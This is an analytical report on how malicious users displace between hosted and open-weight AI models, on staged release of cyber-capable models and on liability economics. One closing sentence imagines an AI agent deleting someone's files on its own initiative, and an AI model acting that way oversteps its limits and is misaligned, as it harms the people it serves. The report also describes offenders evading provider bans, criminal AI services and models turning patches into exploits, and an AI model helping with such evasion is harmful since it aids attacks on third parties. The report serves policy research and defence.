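Ordinary cybercriminals seem to find the move harder. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) looked at discussions on criminal forums, where users at every skill level were exploring open-weight models they could run themselves to avoid moderation, prevent account bans and keep their work private. But they complained that local models made too many mistakes, and they estimated that a good set-up would cost $5,000 to $50,000. A seller of hacking tools concluded that a local model was "more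 of a burden than something productive". Most users instead compared commercial services to find the least restrictive one, and moved or considered moving from one hosted provider to another.

This finding may be out of date. Two of the models that forum users were installing came out in 2023, and the open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested in November 2026 were far more capable. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, covering the first half of 2026, concluded from illicit posts that criminals now had easy access to open-source AI. Flashpoint and Check Point sell security products, and neither measured how many criminals had switched models.

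Forum discussions also give only a partial picture of who the offenders are, because more capable attackers leave far fewer traces there, as Check Point noted. It had found one such case in January, sophisticated malware called VoidLink. One developer had used a paid coding tool from ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, to produce more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week. Check Point had first taken it for several months' work by a team. The developer had the skill to run an open-weight model but chose a commercial product.

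Offenders banned by a hosted provider can also come back. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May that state-backed groups and criminals were still using commercial models. Some had automated account creation and pooled access to several providers, so losing one account did little to disrupt them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* also counts access bought through intermediaries as a substitute for a restricted model. A study that looked only for movement to open-weight models would miss both routes.

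OpenAI also continued to find misuse. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes covert influence accounts that used ChatGPT to write social media posts and automate their work. Transmit Security, another security company, cites a CrowdStrike finding that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550 percent more often than any other model. Mentions are a rough guide to use, since people may discuss ChatGPT because it refused them.

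Some products that seem to show users moving to open-weight models actually run on hosted ones. Google found that the sellers of Xanthorox, a criminal AI service, advertised it as an independent model when it relied on commercial ones, so its customers' requests were still going to the large providers. Other services do use open-weight models. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* estimates that about 70 percent of the purpose-built criminal models it studied were fine-tuned open-source models, while the rest were public models with preset instructions. It does not make clear how many products it examined. It also found that even the most popular uncensored models could not produce a finished hacking tool.

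Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, note that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Many image models are small enough to run on a home computer, and offenders have strong reasons to avoid a provider's monitoring. Many of them probably never tried a hosted service. If so, access restrictions deterred them from applying at all, and a count of refused requests would not include them.

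All these reports cover only the misuse that providers detect on their own servers. Providers detect a lot of it. In one analysis, Anthropic recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity and matched them to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. But providers can't see what a person does after moving to a private copy of an open-weight model, so continued abuse of hosted models is weak evidence that few offenders have left.

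Investigators who work backwards from an attack often can't identify the model either. Google found an exploit for a previously unknown flaw and concluded from the style of the code that criminals had developed it with AI. It did not think they had used its own model, Gemini, but could not say which one they had. Hugging Face had the same problem until OpenAI came forward.

### What happens when other kinds of crime become harder?

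Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, usually by asking whether a measure such as better locks or street lighting pushes crime somewhere else. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. The evaluations contained 574 observations of possible side effects, such as a change in where, when or how people offended. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the observations, and 27 percent showed the opposite effect, called "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also fell outside the project's target.

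The 26 percent is the share of observations that showed any displacement, not the share of crime that moved. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the amount of crime that moved to nearby areas with the reduction the project had achieved. When crime did move, the amount tended to be smaller than the reduction. This is a reasonable argument against assuming that every refused attacker goes elsewhere.

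Something like diffusion of benefits may happen with AI. Check Point found forum users telling newcomers that the easy ways around one provider's safeguards no longer worked, and that providers eventually closed the accounts of people who looked for new ways. A newcomer who reads this may give up on AI altogether, including services with weaker safeguards.

But the comparison with burglary probably makes AI displacement look too small. A burglar who moves to another town has to learn its streets and find somewhere to sell the goods, while a user of OpenRouter can change models in seconds. AI displacement is also harder to measure, because researchers can use police records to check whether burglaries rose in neighbouring streets, but nobody keeps records for private copies of a model. Researchers who used the same method for AI would miss most of the movement and might conclude that hardly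 anyone had moved.

### How providers could measure it

The previous section used d for the share of refused malicious users who move to a substitute. Estimating d requires following people after a refusal. Hosted providers could start with data they already have by publishing how many refused accounts reword the request, give up the task but keep using the service, apply for a trusted-access programme, or stop using the service.

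Some of those people would have left anyway, so the provider also needs a comparison group. A classifier usually gives each request a score and blocks those above a cut-off. Users whose requests score just below the cut-off should be very similar to those whose requests score just above it, so they can serve as the comparison. If, to invent numbers, 120 of 1,000 users just above the cut-off leave within a month, compared with 70 of 1,000 just below it, then the refusals drove away about 50 people, or 5 percent. This estimate would cover only requests near the cut-off, and it would not show where the 50 went.

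OpenRouter could directly measure how often refused requests move to open-weight models, because it handles requests to both closed and open-weight models. It could count how often a customer sends a request to an open-weight model within an hour of a closed model refusing the same request, and publish the total without any of the text. The result would probably be too high for AI users in general, since people choose OpenRouter partly because it makes switching easy. OpenRouter also accounted for only about 1 percent of worldwide spending on running AI models in 2025, according to Eastwood.

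The 19-day suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 offers another test. Hugging Face and OpenRouter could compare downloads and use of open-weight models before, during and after it. A jump in June would show how people respond when a provider withdraws a model from everyone. A smaller rise that began in July and continued might reflect the stricter classifier Anthropic added when the model returned, though researchers would have to allow for new models released around the same time.

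Anthropic and OpenAI could also survey the applicants they reject for trusted access. A small testing firm that had switched to GLM would probably be willing to say so. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends that release reviews measure the burden on legitimate work separately from the deterrence of misuse, and a survey could supply much of the data on that burden.

It would supply very little of the second, because malicious applicants are unlikely to answer honestly. The best evidence about them would probably come from criminal investigations. Police who seize a suspect's computer could record which models were on it, then ask hosted providers whether the suspect had an account and what happened to it. A refusal or ban shortly before the first download would be good evidence of displacement. Even a large collection of such cases would cover only the offenders whom the police catch, who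 may be the least careful.

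## Whom does holding a model back delay?

Holding a model back delays only the people who cannot get a similar one elsewhere. If a criminal group can steal or buy an equivalent within three months, while a water company would need two years, restricting the model mostly delays the water company. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* builds a mathematical model around this comparison. Nobody has measured most of its inputs, but researchers have estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has also published what it fixed with early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

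### Who finds a substitute first?

Commey considers three groups. Sophisticated attackers include state agencies and organised criminals, while opportunistic attackers have few resources. Defenders are the many companies, public bodies and volunteer maintainers who protect their own software. They often can't get a substitute for a withheld model in the ways sophisticated attackers can, such as by theft.

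While a model is restricted, each group finds a substitute at a random time, at a constant average rate. Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated attackers is 0.95 per year, which gives an average wait of 1/0.95, or about 1.05 years. For defenders, the rate is 0.70 per year and the average wait is about 1.43 years. If a group has several routes to a substitute, their rates add up, so a new route always shortens the average wait.

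The model then adds up how long each group has the capability, counting later years for less. If a group finds substitutes at rate λ and r is the discount rate, the total is:

**discounted years of access = λ / (r × (λ + r))**

With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, sophisticated attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90. A group's total always rises with λ, the rate at which it finds substitutes, so restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Immediate open release would give both groups the maximum of 2.86 years and remove the advantage.

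This doesn't settle whether to release, because release also gives attackers more capability. After one year of restriction, the chance that a group still has no substitute is e^(−λ), which is 39 percent for sophisticated attackers and 50 percent for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, immediate release therefore adds more to what defenders can do by that date. But opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get the capability, so release gives them nearly all of it. They gain the most from open weights, and restriction delays them more reliably than other attackers.

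Other numbers can reverse the result, so that sophisticated attackers gain more from release than defenders do. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds about 3.7 times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders' after a year. Attackers who find substitutes faster than defenders can also gain more, if the model is several times more useful for attack than for defence.

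The model treats each group's search as independent, which is a weakness. When a company publishes an open-weight model, attackers and defenders can download it on the same day. Any difference in their speed must then come from other ways of getting access, such as theft, or from the resources needed to run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI processors) for Kimi K3, so a small hospital may be able to download the model long before it can run it. The hospital could rent access from a hosting company, but only if its privacy rules allow that.

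### How long a head start do defenders need?

Some developers try to delay attackers more than defenders by creating a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a model and the public does not. It works only if the defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let m be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, s the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and t the length of the window in years. Commey gives the chance of success as:

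**m / (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s) × t))**

The first factor is the chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute, however long that takes. The second is the chance that either happens before the window closes.

Suppose defenders need two years on average to deploy protection (m = 0.5), attackers need three months to find a substitute (s = 4), and the window lasts a year. The chance is 0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)), or about 11 percent. A longer window would hardly help, because even an endless one gives only 11.1 percent. Doubling the speed of deployment would raise the chance to 20 percent.

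With Commey's baseline rates, defenders take about five months (m = 2.5) and attackers just over a year (s = 0.95). A six-month window gives 2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−1.725)), or about 60 percent. The length of the window matters more here, since an unlimited window would give 72 percent.

At these rates, Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 would give a defender about a 9 percent chance of deploying protection in time. The chance would be 36 percent for a defender who took a month on average. The delay may still have helped Z.ai's own safety work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI's and Anthropic's lasting registration rules for their most capable cyber models.

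The formula covers one typical deployment. It leaves out faulty patches and recipients who leak the model. It also omits how many people the selected defenders protect, which Commey handles separately. A bank with early access might have a 60 percent chance of fixing its systems in time, while a clinic that uses different software and has no access gets no benefit from the bank's work.

### Which release policy does the model favour?

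Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by release, immediate open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Commey gives each a score that combines the benefits of access, the harm from attacks and the disadvantage of being unable to recall published weights. The safeguards in this comparison stop some opportunistic attackers, but sophisticated attackers can remove them.

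With the baseline numbers, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights. Commey advises against treating that length as a recommendation, because the model's windows were capped at two years and the best one was close to the cap.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including how fast attackers find substitutes, how common opportunistic misuse is, and how much people benefit from open access. Safeguarded open weights scored best in 43.6 percent of the combinations, a defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent, and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 percent.

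These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. When Commey narrowed all the ranges, controlled access won 7.7 percent of the time. With wider ranges, it won 32.3 percent of the time, almost as often as safeguarded open weights, at 33.4 percent. A reader who thinks extreme values are plausible would therefore find controlled access much more attractive than one who does not.

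Attackers' speed matters less than the argument about delay might suggest. Controlled access was the best option in 25.3 percent of the combinations in the slowest quarter of attacker speeds and 12.9 percent in the fastest. Its share rose from 2.5 percent in the lowest quarter for opportunistic misuse to 38.2 percent in the highest, and fell from 31.5 to 6.5 percent as the assumed benefits of wider access rose. A developer who wants to defend a restriction therefore needs evidence about low-skilled attackers and the value of the work the restriction prevents, as well as about state hackers.

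### A game that favours defenders first

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues more firmly for giving defenders early access. It models a game in which a developer decides how many weeks defenders will have a new model before everyone else. A defender and an attacker then race over the same software flaws, and each can attempt one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it.

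Each attempt's chance of success depends on the model. With Mythos Preview, for example, an attempt to write an exploit succeeds 26 percent of the time, so writing one takes about 1/0.26, or 3.8, weeks on average. With the older Claude Opus 4.6, the chance is 14 percent and the average is about 7.1 weeks. The averages below are totals for all the steps. They leave out the attacker's route through the patch and assume that the window stays open throughout.

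| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker has an exploit after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (both use Opus 4.6) | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Giving the new model to both sides makes both faster, but the attacker's lead grows from about one and a half weeks to three. The defender has more steps, and at least one, shipping the patch, takes a week whichever model the defender has. If only the defender has the new model, the patch comes out about a week and a half before the exploit is ready.

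Landolt and colleagues found that the frequency of attacks was 0.34 when both sides had Mythos Preview and 0.26 when only the defender did, a fall of about a quarter. Some attacks remained, partly because users install patches slowly. At the averages in the table, only about one user in six would have the patch when the exploit was ready. In a version with two flaws, the developer's best choice was a 24-week window, which reduced the frequency from 0.34 to 0.27.

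They then tested the result by drawing the success rates at random, 150 times for each of four steps from one model to the next. Early access for defenders was the best policy in 80 to 95 percent of the draws, depending on the step, and the share was highest for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

But the success rates are estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers had it play a panel of five experts, with roles such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and estimate from benchmark results how often each step would succeed in a week. Because one model played all five roles, they may share its mistakes. The random draws are based on how much the five disagreed, so they could easily understate the uncertainty. The researchers also had no data on what delay costs a developer, and a higher cost shortens the best window.

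A more important assumption is that attackers cannot get the new capability until the developer releases the model (in Commey's terms, s is zero during the window). Under that assumption, a 24-week window succeeds 68 percent of the time if defenders deploy at Commey's baseline rate. The figure falls to 58 percent if attackers get the capability elsewhere at Commey's baseline rate, and to 37 percent if they need only three months on average. The game is therefore a good reason to give defenders access first when attackers have no substitute, but a developer cannot use it to find out whether attackers have one.

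The game also helps the defender by assuming they can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. Another assumption, that the attacker cares only about doing damage and never about costs, helps the attacker, so real attacks would probably be less frequent than in the game.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight releases are the only kind of substitute that researchers can date precisely. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cybersecurity. The institute describes this lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the closed models.

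The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, a model four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

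Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the research organisation's findings, includes an October 2026 comparison of GLM-5.3 with closed models in cybersecurity. Epoch AI also measured the lag in general capability. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

| Estimate | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|
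| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Mixed, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Mixed, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

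AISI and Epoch used different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the lag has grown since July. The split in *How far behind are open models?* suggests that the choice of test can matter as much as the date. Developers can train on public benchmark questions or similar ones, so the private results may better indicate how models perform on unfamiliar work.

An average lag is also of little use for predicting how soon other models will match a sudden jump. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits and estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. AISI warned that its figures did not predict how soon open-weight models would match that jump.

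They had clearly not matched it by July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 produced no exploit that could run an attacker's own code, while the strongest models produced one for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

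However, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody gave it a way in. An attacker targeting such a network doesn't need to wait for an open-weight equivalent of Mythos.

The lag also depends on the task. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios. It trailed both on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into exploits. CyberGym may no longer separate the strongest models well, because Mythos Preview had already scored close to the maximum. Even so, the results suggest that attackers may get a substitute for a withheld model for finding flaws several months before they get one for exploiting them.

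The measured lag can't be used directly as the attackers' waiting time in Commey's formula, because sophisticated attackers may steal or buy access sooner, while others may need months after a release to make use of it. The formula also assumes that a substitute could arrive on any day. If the average wait is six months (s = 2) and defenders deploy at the baseline rate, a six-month window succeeds about 50 percent of the time. If the substitute always arrived after exactly six months, the figure would be 71 percent. So even knowing the average lag exactly would leave the value of a window quite uncertain.

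Price especially affects opportunistic attackers. AISI calculated that, at developers' advertised prices, a long run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but somebody with little money could afford to try it against many targets.

### What Mozilla fixed

Mozilla has given the most detailed public account of how a Glasswing partner used early access. It used Mythos Preview to find 271 security flaws in Firefox and fixed them in version 150. Of these, 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in total in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

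An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws, of which Mozilla rated 14 as high severity. Anthropic reported that 22 was more than Firefox had received from all sources in any single month of 2025. The jump from 22 to 271 reflects more than the difference between the two models, because Mozilla had also become better at using them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the improvement both to more capable models and to better techniques for directing them and filtering out false reports.

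Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes from this work that defenders can win against zero-days, which are flaws that attackers know about before the people who could fix them. Software makers had long accepted that they could not eliminate these flaws, and tried instead to make them so expensive to find that only the richest attackers could afford them. Mozilla argues, as quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, that attackers benefit when machines can find flaws that people cannot, because an attacker needs only one and can spend months looking for it. That advantage shrinks if defenders can find all of them cheaply.

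The 271 fixes are good evidence that a well-organised defender can turn early access into patches within weeks. They are weaker evidence that early access prevented attacks, because nobody knows how many of the flaws an attacker would have found. Firefox is also an unusually favourable case because one organisation controls the code and can send updates to hundreds of millions of users, whereas a power company may depend on equipment from dozens of suppliers.

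Fixing a flaw can also help attackers for a while. Anyone can compare the old and new code and work out how to attack people who have not updated. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* tested this with 18 recent Firefox patches, and Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of them without help. Mythos Preview also built eight exploits from 21 patches to the core of Windows without seeing the source code. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits when the company turned off their safeguards.

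A Firefox fix takes a median of 19 days to reach a release, while Anthropic found that businesses often need many weeks or months to install updates. By October, an open-weight model could exploit even the shorter delay. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working exploits that needed only one click from the user. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

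This changes what counts as deployment in Commey's formula. A defender has deployed protection only once users have installed the patch, not when it writes or publishes one. An attacker who starts from the patch doesn't need to find the flaw, so a much weaker substitute for the withheld model will do. A defender-first programme that produces hundreds of patches at once could leave organisations that are slow to install them worse off for a time than if nobody had found the flaws.

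Other reports suggest that finding flaws is no longer the slow step. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a spike in published vulnerabilities after the release of Mythos. In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn argued in September that Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak were running out of time because of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, and that deploying the fixes was the hard part. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* similarly argues that hospitals cannot change their systems in a week, the way a ransomware gang can change its tactics.

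The US government has tried to speed up this step with a clearing house called Gold Eagle, announced on 14 July 2026. It checks and ranks flaws that people find with AI and passes them to government and infrastructure defenders. Commey notes that the announcement didn't report how quickly anyone fixed the flaws, and recommends tying the end of a window to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of systems they protect. A developer that followed this advice would have to collect those numbers from its partners and would then know whether a longer window was worth having.

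### Limited release as a test

A limited release also lets a developer learn about the model's risks. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model this process in two periods. In the first, a developer releases a model to some or all users. In the second, the developer uses what it has learned to decide whether to release the model widely or withdraw it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is equally likely to bring a net benefit of 10 or a net harm of 14. Releasing it to everyone has an expected value of −2, so a cautious regulator would refuse. But if a small test reveals which case is true, the regulator can release the model if it is beneficial and withhold it otherwise. The expected value is then 5, minus the harm done during the test.

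In the model, a larger test is more likely to produce useful information, but each additional user adds less. If 10,000 users would be enough to learn the answer for certain, one version of the formula gives a 10 percent chance of learning it with 100 users and a 50 percent chance with 2,500. The best test size balances the chance of learning something useful against the harm the test itself may cause. Guerreiro and colleagues find that an unregulated developer tests on too many people, because it bears little of the harm to others and tends to be more optimistic about the risk.

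The proposed solution is approval in two stages. A regulator limits the number of users in the first stage, which serves as a test, and then decides whether the release can go ahead. A tax on harm works less well, because an optimistic developer expects to pay very little. The release of GPT-5.6 in June and July roughly followed the two-stage pattern.

Testing a model by releasing it is useful only if the developer can reverse the first release. Otherwise, what the developer learns comes too late to change anything. The regulator then has to decide at the start whether the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, and in the example above it would refuse. So a developer that plans to publish weights should learn what it can while it still hosts the model. Z.ai could have changed its decision based on what it learned during its two weeks with security partners before publication, but not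 based on anything it learned later from users who downloaded the weights.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Glasswing as an example of this kind of test, but it fits their model only partly. The test users in the model are a sample of the population, while Anthropic chose organisations with critical software to protect. Such partners can show how well Mythos finds flaws and how often it makes mistakes, but they are much less likely to show what a ransomware gang would do with it. Learning that requires red-teaming, which Guerreiro and colleagues leave out of their model for simplicity.

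## Who bears the cost of harm, and how does that affect safety spending?

A developer has less reason to prevent harm when other people pay for it. If $2 million of extra safety work on a model would prevent $10 million of harm, a developer that had to pay for all of the harm would come out $8 million ahead by doing the work. A developer that expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm, in compensation or lost business, would spend $2 million to save $1 million, so it would probably not do the work.

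Displacement makes this problem worse. If a man whom a hosted provider refused to help uses an open-weight model to break into a company, he is responsible for the attack, but the police may never find him, and he may be unable to pay for the damage if they do. The provider that refused him did what it could, and the open-weight model's developer may never learn that he used it. The company bears most of the loss, although it had no say in the model's release.

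Research on how to correct these incentives consists mainly of economic models and legal arguments, with very little data on what developers would spend on safety under different rules. The economic models disagree on whether a rule that applies only to deployers can make AI products less safe.

### Can customers pay a developer to be safer?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider sells access to an AI model and several competing firms build it into their products. For example, if a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the provider loses nothing directly. Tsoy considers everyday errors like this one, which more training data can reduce, but not catastrophes.

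The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safer.
2. The provider negotiates an access fee with each firm.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

The provider benefits from its safety spending only through the higher fee firms will pay for a model that causes fewer accidents. But it negotiates that fee after it has spent the money, and it receives only part of what the firms gain.

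Tsoy measures safety by the amount of useful training data behind each firm's product:

**safety level = k + n^ρ**

Here k is the firm's own data and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data is less useful for a firm's particular task than data the firm collects itself. Each firm adds enough data to reach its target level. If the provider adds more, every firm adds less, and the total stays at the target until the provider's contribution alone exceeds it.

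As long as the firms are still adding data, a provider that spends too little makes safety more expensive but does not make the firms' products less safe. The expense rises because ten travel agencies each pay to collect similar examples that the provider could have collected once for all of them. If the provider serves so many firms that its own work exceeds their target, the firms add no data, so the provider's underspending does lower safety.

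The shortfall can be large. If the provider captures half of each firm's gain, ρ is 0.5 and firms pay a flat subscription, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit. Charging by the token, as Anthropic does for Mythos, increases the shortfall because it also discourages use. With five firms whose products are moderately similar, the provider's share falls to about 18 percent.

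Each firm, by contrast, aims for more safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer product wins customers from rivals. In the same example, the firms' target is about 50 percent above that level if doubling the data halves the cost of accidents. However, the industry's profit is a low standard because it excludes harm to the public that no company pays for.

Tsoy also works out what several rules would do.

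| Rule | Effect on safety spending | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for the firms' products | No effect if the minimum is below the firms' target; above it, firms must reach the minimum and the provider spends at least as much as before | Firms may stop using the model if the rule is too strict |
| Minimum safety spending for the provider | The provider may spend more and the firms less, but the total does not fall | The provider may leave the market |
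| Higher fines for accidents | The total rises | Profits fall, which may slow adoption |
| Subsidies for safety work | The total rises if the money goes to whoever sets the safety level | The government has to find the money |
| Moving part of the firms' existing liability to the provider | None | The access fee rises |

If the law moves $1 million of expected claims from a travel agency to the provider, the provider raises its fee by $1 million, and neither company gains or loses. For this case, Tsoy assumes that they negotiate the agency's safety spending along with the fee, so the provider can insist on enough of it. New liability, by contrast, makes companies pay for harm that they previously left to the victims. This increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the harm. Otherwise, it mainly makes the whole business less profitable, and safety spending may even fall.

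### How a safety minimum can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches a less reassuring conclusion about rules for deployers. In its model, a developer brings a technology to some level of safety, then a specialist adapts it for a particular use and may make it safer. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share in proportions they agree in advance. The cost of safety work rises with the square of the improvement, so two companies that each do half the work spend less in total than one company doing all of it.

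The table works through one of the paper's examples, in which both companies have the same costs. It assumes they always split the revenue equally. The units are arbitrary.

| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
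| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, a developer that contributed nothing would lose revenue, because the specialist would stop at a safety level of 0.25. With a minimum of 0.49, the specialist has to reach that level whatever the developer does, so the developer stops spending and still collects half the revenue. The product ends up slightly less safe than it was before the rule, and the specialist's profit almost disappears.

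With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it the most, by about a quarter. The problem does not depend on the equal split. When Laufer and colleagues let the companies renegotiate their shares after the regulator announced the 0.49 minimum, final safety still fell to 0.49. They also prove that some weak minimum will lower safety whenever the two companies share revenue and have costs of this form.

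A minimum of 0.60 makes the product safer, but the specialist pays for nearly all of the improvement. In this example, setting minimums for both companies doubles safety and raises both profits. The companies could not have agreed to this by themselves, because once the developer had reached 0.50, the specialist would have earned more by stopping at 0.75 than by continuing to 1.00, and the developer would have expected that. The rule lets each company rely on the other to do its share.

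Backfiring does not occur in Tsoy's model. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler costs and its lack of downstream competition and detailed bargaining. The timing of the deal probably matters too. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after doing the safety work, so it can charge firms for the compliance costs it saves them. In the earlier paper, the developer has already agreed its share, so it gets no more for doing the safety work itself. A regulator that plans to set a minimum only for deployers should therefore find out how they pay their developers.

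Neither kind of payment exists when a developer gives its weights away. Tsoy finds that the option of using an open-weight model lowers the fee a provider can charge but doesn't change how much anyone spends on safety. But a firm that switches to the open model loses the benefit of the provider's further safety work. If the hospital in the earlier example runs such a model and the EU later imposes a safety minimum on its triage system, the hospital has to meet that minimum alone or choose another model.

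### How much should a company under attack pay?

The previous section's formula for a defender-first window treats defenders' speed as fixed. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, considers what would make defenders use the time well. A bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the ones it finds, while the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. A window gives the bank time to repair flaws before an attack can begin, and the bank's liability for a breach determines how hard it works during that time.

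Gans finds that making the bank liable for only part of the harm can be better than making it liable for all of it, even with a window. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws soon has a reason to hurry. Greater liability makes the bank spend more on defence, but part of that spending only offsets the attacker's extra effort.

For example, suppose a bank liable for 60 percent of the harm spends $20 million on defence, and the expected harm is $50 million. The total cost to society is $70 million. Under full liability, the bank spends $35 million. If the attacker kept to the same pace, the expected harm would fall to $30 million and the total to $65 million. But the attacker hurries, so the expected harm falls only to $40 million. The total rises to $75 million because the extra $15 million of defence prevents only $10 million of harm. The bank may still choose to spend the extra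 money, because an attacker who expects the stronger defence will not slow down if the bank quietly spends less.

A longer window weakens this objection to full liability because the bank can do more of its work while the attacker is shut out and cannot respond by hurrying. The best level of liability therefore rises or stays the same as the window gets longer. If the bank has few flaws to begin with, a long enough window makes full liability the best rule.

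But a longer window also delays access for everybody else. Gans finds that a shorter window with partial liability can be better when wider access is very valuable. Tools that help both sides find flaws faster make staged access the best choice in more situations, but they do not necessarily justify a longer window.

In this model, liability falls on the bank defending itself, so the results don't show whether the AI developer should pay for a breach. They do suggest that a court or regulator should consider how much time a company had to repair its flaws. A bank that spent six months using a restricted AI model has less excuse for an unrepaired flaw than a clinic that got the model on the same day as its attackers. Partial liability also leaves others to bear some of the harm. In the example above, that share is 40 percent, and it may well fall on the bank's customers.

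### Developers, deployers or both?

The case for making developers liable is strongest for hosted models, because the developer can still monitor, block and repair them. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that this liability should rest mainly on negligence, which makes a developer pay for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care.

Many legal scholars prefer strict liability for AI, under which a developer pays for the harm even if it was careful. This would spare victims from proving what went wrong inside a company. Ramakrishnan objects that a powerful model also benefits many people who never pay its developer. A developer that had to pay for all the harm but received only part of the benefit might withhold a model that was good for society overall. A negligence rule lets a court consider those wider benefits when it decides what was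 reasonable.

Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule to help victims who cannot get evidence of carelessness. If a model's behaviour closely resembled a crime or clearly fell short of the safety people could expect, a jury could hear the case without further proof that the developer had been careless. The rule would probably help someone whose files an AI agent deleted on its own initiative more than it would help the victim of a criminal who instructed the model.

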